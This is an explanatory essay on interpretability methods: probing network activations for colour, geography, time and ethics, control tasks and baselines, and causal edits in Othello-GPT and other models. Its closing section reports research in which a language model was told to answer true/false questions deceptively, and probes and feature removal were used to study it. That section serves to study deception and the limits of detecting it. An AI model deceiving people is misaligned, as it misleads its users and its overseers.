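Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At the first level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it.

A state can satisfy one level and fail another. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them heavily before a simple decoder could find the objects. The fusiform face area, a brain region, carries information about faces in a more usable form. Interventions provide evidence that people use this information. Electrical stimulation of the area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other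 visual abilities.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which suit different kinds of research. But the first level gives no way to identify errors like the wrong reach of the person in prism glasses. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a person always reaches towards the side their internal state indicates. We can measure the information in that state in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.

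| Viewing conditions | Reaches the correct way | Information about the object's side |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 100% | 1 bit |
| Prism glasses | 0% | 1 bit |
| Thick fog | 80% | 0.28 bits |

By this measure, the person wearing the glasses, who always reaches the wrong way, has as much information as someone with a clear view, and far more than the person in the fog, who usually reaches the right way. The measure depends only on how well we could work out which side the object is on from the internal state, if we could interpret that state however we liked. A probe trained while the person wore the glasses would learn the reversed relationship and score 100%, while one trained beforehand and left unchanged would score 0%.

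We can detect an error only if we keep the interpretation fixed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) makes this a general requirement for a system to understand something. The rules connecting the system's internal model to the world must belong to the system, operate automatically, and be in place when people put it to use. On this view, a probe that researchers train later can show that a network carries information, but not that the network can use it. In the corridor, if an engineer changed *g* to *z* − 1.5 after someone switched on the lamp, the equation would hold again, but the robot would still miss the dock.

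Settling how to interpret a state doesn't tell us whether an error comes from the state or from how it is used. Baker and colleagues suggest that the wearer's visual system may still carry good information about where the object is, and that the fault may lie in how this information guides the hand, which they call "misuse". The same ambiguity arises with the docking robot if the lamp stays on. An engineer can subtract 1.5 from *z*, or leave *z* alone and raise the fixed number 7 to 8.5. Either repair gets the robot to the dock, so its recovery doesn't show whether the state was wrong or later processing misused it.

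### Who chooses the model?

The corridor robot fails Li and colleagues' equation when the lamp is on because we chose a model consisting of positions. If we had instead chosen "position, plus 1.5 metres if the lamp is on", the equation would hold everywhere and the robot's state would never be wrong. This *φ* is also a linear function of *p* and *b*, so allowing only linear maps would not exclude it.

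Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss the disjunction problem as it arises in choosing between models of a network that judges whether two objects are the same. If one particular pair of different objects puts the network into the state it normally enters for identical objects, we would like to say that it misrepresents them as the same. But a model with the variable "the same, or this particular pair" fits the network's behaviour better, and on that model the network has made no mistake.

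To keep the possibility of error, we have to prefer a model that fits the network slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest doing so because the simpler model may give better predictions in general, or because the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason is stronger because it depends on what the system does. If a robot backed up and tried again after missing the dock, we would have a reason to choose positions, and we could not get that reason from the fit between *z* and the corridor.

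### How simple is simple enough?

Many researchers allow only linear maps for *g*, assuming that the later layers can easily use whatever a linear map can extract. Baker and colleagues point out that this restriction may be too strict, because single neurons can perform nonlinear computations. It may also be too loose, because a linear map can combine every neuron in a region, while a real neuron connects to only some of them.

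Relaxing the restriction on these maps weakens the test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. They also tested language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Yet the researchers found complicated maps under which edits to the models' internal states changed the answers as a simple algorithm for the task predicted, with 100% accuracy.

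In a model with 410 million weights, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, and by the end a linear map gave a nearly perfect match. Researchers can therefore usefully report how complex a map they needed, but there is no agreed limit beyond which a map is too complex to count as evidence.

Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a competent English language model with one extra neuron. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Elsewhere in the same layer, the model records whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose between "is" and "are".

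In an example with invented numbers, the extra neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, while the number signal is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). A linear map can combine the two signals into one variable that lies halfway between them. Copying that variable from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 to both signals, giving (0, 1). The number signal is now plural, so the model writes "are". A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose its verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found misleading variables of this kind in trained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

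Harding's rule that an edit should leave other properties unchanged would expose the error in this example, because the edit also changed the signal for grammatical number. But the researcher would have to think to check that signal. Nobody can train a probe for every property a network might encode, so Harding recommends controlling for any property that appears in a plausible explanation of the network's behaviour.

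## What probes find and what they leave open

Most evidence that a network represents something about the world starts with a probe. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the information they could extract from networks' activations, much of it about grammar and sentence structure. Others have since probed for colours, maps, dates, emotions and ethical theories.

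### Building a probe

To look for latitude, we run each city's name through a language model and copy the activation at one layer, usually at the name's last token. We label each activation with the city's latitude from an atlas and set some of the cities aside. Using the rest, we look for a weight for each number in the activation, so that multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the latitude. Then we test the same weights on the cities we set aside.

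Here is an example with invented activations that contain only two numbers.

| City | Activation | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo (training) | (1, 1) | 30 | 30 |
| Madrid (training) | (2, 1) | 40 | 40 |
| Oslo (training) | (2, 2) | 60 | 60 |
| Tunis (held out) | (1, 1.5) | 37 | 40 |
| Rome (held out) | (2, 1.2) | 42 | 44 |
| Berlin (held out) | (1, 2) | 53 | 50 |

Weights of 10 and 20 fit the three training cities exactly. In general no weights fit perfectly, so researchers often use a method called ridge regression. If *A* is a table with one row of activations per training city and *y* is the list of latitudes, the chosen weights are

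*w* = argmin ( ‖*y* − *Aw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖² ) = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*y*

"Argmin" means the weights that make the sum in brackets as small as possible. The first part of the sum is the total squared error. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training cities. λ sets the size of the penalty and is 0 in the example.

The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. The held-out errors are 3, 2 and −3 degrees, and their squares add up to 22. The average held-out latitude is 44 degrees, and guessing it each time would give squared errors that add up to 134. So R² is 1 − 22/134, or 0.84. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

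### Colour words

In an early study of this kind, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. They used a chart of 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and located every sample in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then took the activations for the 18 most common names from three language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

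One of their tests, which involved no training, compared two rankings of all the pairs of colour words, one by how similar their activations were and the other by how similar the colours look to people. With sentences taken from the web, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.26 and 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. A score of 0.26 means the rankings agree about which of two pairs is more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours.

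They also trained linear probes to predict a sample's position in CIELAB. As a control, they trained the same probes with the samples' colours randomly swapped, then subtracted the control score from the original score. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78 when every colour word appeared in the same set of simple sentences.

The task behind these much more impressive-looking scores was easier than it appears. The researchers represented each sample by averaging the activations of the names people had given it, so a held-out sample was a new blend of the same 18 words. With about a thousand numbers per word, a linear map can send those words almost anywhere. If half the people call a sample red and half call it orange, their answers alone place it between the two. Much of the score may therefore come from how people named the samples, and swapping the colours does not control for this. Simple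 counts of which words appear near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test.

The test without training doesn't have this problem. In that test, one of the word-count baselines scored 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. Language models trained on text seem to reflect how colours look, but in 2021 they did so only slightly better than fixed word vectors. In preliminary tests of two models trained on images as well as text, Abdou and colleagues found no major differences.

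Newer models show a similar match, but not at every layer. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that it is strongest in the early and middle layers and then declines towards the output. It suggests that information about how colours look helps with intermediate processing, but training rewards only predicting text. Descriptions with a basic colour word matched human vision better than figurative ones. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) describes the same rise and fall for other kinds of perception, so a researcher who probed only the last layer could miss the structure.

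### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in existing language models, mainly Meta's Llama-2 family, and trained only the probes. Their data included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They gave the model each name on its own, and the probe had to predict the place's latitude and longitude or the person's year of death from the activation at the last token.

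| What the probe predicted | R², Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | R², Llama-2 with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

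The scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Prompting the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. More flexible, nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out how these scores could be misleading. Suppose the model had one signal for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, but no information about where those countries are. A probe could learn to multiply each country's signal by that country's latitude, and would place every city in the middle of its country. The probe would have learned the countries' locations from the coordinates used to train it, not from the model.

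To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. They took this as weak evidence that the model had learned the layout, while the probe had memorised how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that signals for larger regions could produce the same result.

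Later work has complicated the idea that a model holds a flat map that a linear probe can read. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights and fitted curved features to the release dates and American places. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), linear probes could recover coordinates from a language model's internal states, but nonlinear probes were more accurate. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed for the positions of objects in synthetic scenes. Such scenes are useful because a model has to work out where the objects are, whereas it can memorise where Paris is during training.

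### When the probe does the work

A country-by-country probe supplies geographic information itself, and a more powerful probe can supply much more, as when an image-recognition program finds a robot's position in a barely processed camera image. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke compares such a probe to a mind-reader who knows German and finds a pattern for German verbs in the brain of someone who can't recognise them.

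The standard precaution is to use a simple probe, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure whether a probe is simple enough. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might get label 12 and keep it wherever it appeared. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

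| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are nearly equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can also learn almost any labels it is given, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same kind scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

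Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

A weakness of this method is that a high control score may reflect the state as well as the probe, because a state that identifies the word makes random labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring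 instead how briefly we can describe the labels to someone who already has the internal states. If the labels follow a pattern in the states, a short rule is enough, whereas memorised labels need a long list.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around whatever shortcut they suspect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that track whether a count is odd or even. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes trained with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead it to the right answer if copied into a run where it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting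 how far along each state was. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average gap was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a highly selective probe may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. In the corridor with the lamp off, a linear probe on *z* scores a perfect R² for position, and it is selective because it could not learn random labels for the half-metre marks. But a new probe would score just as well on an untrained network that multiplied the sensor reading by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Researchers check for this by probing a network with random weights, or the input itself. If those probes score as well as the one on the trained network, training has not made the fact any easier to read.

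### What word counts already contain

A language model's input is text, which contains a good deal of geography before any network processes it. Li and colleagues raised this worry about the maps in Llama-2. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues have since explained how word counts alone can produce such a map (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

They start from the observation that words for nearby places or times tend to appear together. If *P*(*i*) is how often word *i* occurs, they assume that two place names appear together with probability

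*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*) × *C*(*d*)

where *C*(*d*) depends only on the distance *d* between the places. Suppose two names would appear together once in a million passages by chance. If *C* is 5 for neighbours, neighbouring places appear together five times in a million.

Simple word-embedding programs, which give each word one fixed vector, compress a huge table of these counts into its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the counts depend only on distance, the patterns are waves across the map, with the broadest waves strongest. For places along a line, the broadest wave rises across most of the range, so it puts most of the places in order. Adding a few shorter waves in the right proportions gives a good approximation to the coordinate. A linear probe can do this because it adds its inputs in fixed proportions. For the months of the year, the same mathematics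 arranges the months in a circle.

The circle remained even when the researchers removed every count of two months appearing together, because other words also reflect the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", so the months can be put in order by how often they appear with such words. The predicted shapes also matched the internal states of large language models.

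Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result this could explain. He trained the same kind of probe on the same places and people, but used fixed word vectors instead of a language model's activations. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. The table covers the names that have all these vectors.

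| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

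The article vectors come from a program that does not process names in context, yet they match or beat Pythia on most of the scores. They have an advantage, because the program's input already specifies which Paris or Alexander is meant, while a language model has to infer this from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Llama-2 is clearly more precise about places, and most of that precision comes from its layers, since its vectors for the names' last tokens score only 0.49 and 0.56 before any processing.

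Much of what Llama-2 has learned beyond these associations is which country a place is in. A predictor that is given only the country, and always guesses the average location of that country's places, scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is better than any Llama-2 probe, so a probe could reach an R² of 0.91 even if Llama-2 represented nothing about where places are within their countries. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35.

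Llama-2's activations did, however, contain some information about location within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything about a place's country from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. A probe trained to score well overall mainly captures differences between countries, so it can understate what the activations contain about smaller distances.

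He also repeated the test with whole continents held out, and every method did worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the typical error in longitude for Llama-2 was about 150 degrees, roughly the distance from Chicago to Uzbekistan. These errors could mean that the model lacks a world map, or that the probe converts the map to coordinates incorrectly. If the map is built from waves, or is curved in some other way, a straight-line rule fitted to the other continents will give wrong locations for the Americas even if the model has them in the right place.

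Fixed word vectors also do well at identifying emotions. Another group had reported in 2026 that activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveal which emotion a story's character feels, even when the writer was told never to name it. Barenholtz used similar stories with twelve emotions, and averages of fixed word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A story about a desperate man can leave out the word "desperate" but still contain clues to how he feels, such as an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left.

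A language model could still have a map despite these results. Words for nearby places appear together because the places are near each other, so a structure that comes from word counts can match the world, and a model could use it to answer questions about distance. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and the largest language model he tested dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. But his results show that a good score on held-out places can't establish whether a model has a map, because fixed word vectors also score well. He suggests that every such study report the word vectors' score alongside the language model's.

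### When the probe follows something else

A probe can also pick up something that is only correlated with its label. The probe trained in the dark corridor scores perfectly, even on new positions, as long as the lamp stays off. With the lamp on, every prediction is 1.5 metres too high, and R² falls to about 0.73 if the robot's positions are spread evenly. Holding out some of the data would not have revealed this, because all the data came from the corridor with the lamp off. The remedy is to test the probe on data in which the label and its likely correlates vary independently.

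In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained linear probes on six models with up to 72 billion weights to judge scenarios about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and everyday morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes were 95% accurate for virtue and 84% for consequences. Probes trained on one kind of scenario sometimes worked on another and sometimes failed completely. The researchers took this as evidence that the models represent several ethical theories rather than just a single scale from good to bad.

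After submitting the paper, the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' answers before and after the rewording correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly depended on the benchmark's phrasing. This also weakens the argument from probes that failed on other kinds of scenario, because if each kind has its own typical wording, a probe that depends on wording will fail on the others too. The researchers also pushed the models' internal states along the directions the probes had found. This changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but it did not make the model's ethical judgements more accurate.

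For geography, Barenholtz recommends testing probes on places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. London, Ontario, would be a mild case. For a stricter test, a researcher could describe an invented town with a Russian name on the coast of Chile and check where the probe places it. The researcher must guess what the probe might be following and have correct labels, which are easier to get from an atlas than from people's opinions.

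### What a successful probe establishes

A good score on held-out cases means that a probe of a certain complexity can recover the dataset's label from the network's internal state, on cases like those tested. If the probe does much worse on a control network with random weights, training made the label easier to recover. If it does much worse on fixed word vectors, the network has captured more than simple associations between words. If the score holds when the wording or setting changes, the probe is less likely to be relying on something that merely correlates with the label.

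A probe may find information that the network does not use. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, points out that a model may compute a signal too late for it to affect the output. Gurnee and Tegmark write that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as the ones that researchers carried out on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

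The score also doesn't determine what the state is about. In the dark corridor, a probe that doubles *z* predicts the light reading as perfectly as the other probe predicts the position. With the lamp on, only the position probe goes wrong, but this doesn't show that *z* is about light. If *z* is about position, as it is for the docking robot on Shea's theory, the position probe goes wrong because *z* misrepresents the position.

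## What changes when internal states are edited

If somebody redraws the map a driver is following, the driver will take wrong turns that we can predict from the new drawing. Researchers apply the same reasoning to test whether a network uses the information that a probe has found. If the network uses an internal state as a map, editing that state should change the output in the way we would predict from the edited map, much as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal test requires.

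Suppose one layer of the corridor robot's network holds two numbers, and both equal the robot's position in metres when the lamp is off. The later layers subtract the first number from 7 and drive the robot that many metres towards the dock, ignoring the second number. The robot is at 3 metres, and an engineer edits one number at a time.

| Edit | Internal state | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 3) | 7 metres |
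| add 1 to the first number | (4, 3) | 6 metres |
| add 1 to the second number | (3, 4) | 7 metres |

A probe could read the robot's position equally well from either number, but the robot uses only the first to navigate. Its stopping exactly one metre short also matters, because if it had spun in circles, we would know only that the edit had disrupted something.

### Copying, adding and removing

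In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. If the engineer records the robot's state at 5 metres and copies it into a run that starts at 3, the robot drives 2 metres and stops at 5. The copied values are realistic because the network produced them itself, but the copy also includes everything else the state recorded.

Other edits are more selective. A researcher can choose a direction *v*, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation *h*, and add some multiple of it:

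*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The direction often comes from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average states for two kinds of input. (Some researchers instead rewrite a verbal explanation of the state.)

To remove information, a researcher subtracts whatever part of the state lies along *v*. If *v* has length 1, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

where *h*·*v* means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if *h* is (4, 3) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h*·*v* is 4.8 and the new state is (1.12, −0.84). A probe that reads along *v* now gets 0 for every input. The same information may survive in other directions, so researchers often train a new probe on the edited states and repeat the removal.

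Almost any large edit will change what a network does, so each of these methods needs controls. Researchers make edits of the same size in random directions to measure how much disruption alone changes the network's behavior. They also test the edited network on a task that doesn't need the edited information, to see whether the edit caused general damage, and check that the output still makes sense.

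Liu and Chen's experiment in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) shows why controls matter. They trained networks to predict the paths of two colliding objects in a simulator. They then edited the internal state once to change one object's velocity, let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input, and compared the prediction with the path the object would have taken in the simulator at the new velocity. These edits met the researchers' standard in two of three newly trained networks, while random edits of the same size failed in all three. Edits meant to change an object's position failed the control tests, so Liu and Chen could not attribute any improvement to a change in represented position.

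### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known editing experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as "F4". It received no information about the layout of the board, the colours of the discs or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

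On new games, the second version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left every game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of training.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer.

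| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was itself a small network, so it might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. But the same kind of probe did badly on the network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to recover.

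Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board by changing one square of it at a time. For example, they might take a position with a white disc at E6 and adjust the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. If the network uses this representation to predict legal moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal if the disc at E6 were black.

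The researchers scored the predictions by counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. For example, if the edited board has eight legal moves and the network's eight most probable moves include one illegal move, that counts as two errors, because a legal move has also been left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially convincing because the network cannot have memorised which moves follow a position that never occurs. It seems to compute legal moves from an internal state organised like a board.

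The edits had to cover several layers. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but at the next layer the probe detected the original colour again. Later layers also draw on states from earlier moves, which the edit did not change. The best results came from editing five layers in succession.

The researchers also tested which squares affected a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it was predicting strong moves as well as legal ones.

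### Mine and yours

The linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the random one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by changing the probe's labels. They trained a probe to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

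Suppose, as a simplification, that the network represents a disc as 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc | Signal when black is to move | Signal when white is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | 1 |

To recover the colour, a probe has to reverse the signal on every other turn. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear one can't, because it would have to multiply the signal by a number that depends on whose turn it is. On the same network, linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%.

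The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the state at each layer, without adjusting the state gradually. After they changed a disc's owner, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors on average, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

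A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or just as well a linear representation of squared distance, which the network needs because Newton's law uses it.

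Freeborn argues that the variables deep learning networks use often don't match the natural variables of their subject, and counts this as a shortcoming in their understanding. But in Othello, the network's "mine" and "yours" seem at least as natural as our "black" and "white", because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use the same calculation for either one.

Other studies have also found that models trained on Othello represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

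However, the network does not always need to work out the whole board to find legal moves. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network may have more than one way to find legal moves, and a successful edit to one doesn't rule out the others.

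### Two sets of rules in one network

We can work out the board from a list of moves only if we know the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once, with 20 million move lists from each. In one variant of Othello, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. If a player traps four discs in a row, all four change colour under the ordinary rules, but the middle two stay as they are in the variant. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

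The corridor robot's network gives one answer for an ambiguous reading because its engineers trained it only with the lamp off. The networks in *MetaOthello* learned from both games, so the best prediction for an ambiguous list is a mixture of the moves legal in each.

Chawla and colleagues found that the model used mostly the same board representation for both games. When they edited the representation in one game, directions from a probe trained on the other game worked almost as well as directions from a probe trained on the same game. A smaller signal, which formed around the fourth and fifth of the model's eight layers, indicated which game was more likely.

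To test this signal, the researchers used lists of moves that fitted both games. They measured how much of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. This share was 48% before any edit, rose to 68% when they pushed the signal towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 1% when they pushed it towards the variant. A similar edit to a neighbouring component left the share unchanged.

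Disabling this part of the network lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so its role would be easy to miss in normal use. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

Another variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were no more similar than chance (0.03, where 1 means identical). After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions under the same procedure. They also gave a network moves from one version and rotated its internal states partway through. It then predicted the corresponding moves in the other version almost perfectly, except when they rotated the states at the last layer. So a probe trained on one version would fail on the other,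 even though the network represents both boards in the same way apart from a rotation.

### From countries to capitals

Some calculations in large language models also amount to adding a direction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion weights. Each prompt contained a few examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, putting a word in capital letters or changing a verb to the past tense.

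For several of these tasks, the researchers found that a key step was simple addition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state for "Poland" is (2, 5) and the state for "China" is (7, 1). If a layer adds (3, −1) to both, the results are (5, 4), which later layers turn into "Warsaw", and (10, 0), which they turn into "Beijing". The same vector works for both countries because it represents the relation between a country and its capital, and the original state represents the country.

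Merullo and colleagues say models *sometimes* work like this, so we shouldn't assume that one vector explains every answer about a capital. The addition also doesn't show whether the model represents where a government is or what people write about it.

### Readable but not used

In Othello-GPT, editing the internal states that a probe reads changes the network's predictions. But several studies from 2026 found cases where the information a probe reads differs from the information a model uses.

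In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones very well. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list of 16,384.

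The researchers ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
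| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe had therefore found a direction that the model used. But, like the second number in the robot's state, the features that most resembled that direction mainly changed the probe's reading and had less effect on the model's answers. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the rest. Features that ranked high on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe.

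Removing the shared features changed the model's answers but did not make it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Reporting only that the edit controlled the model's answers might easily give the impression that it had switched off deception.

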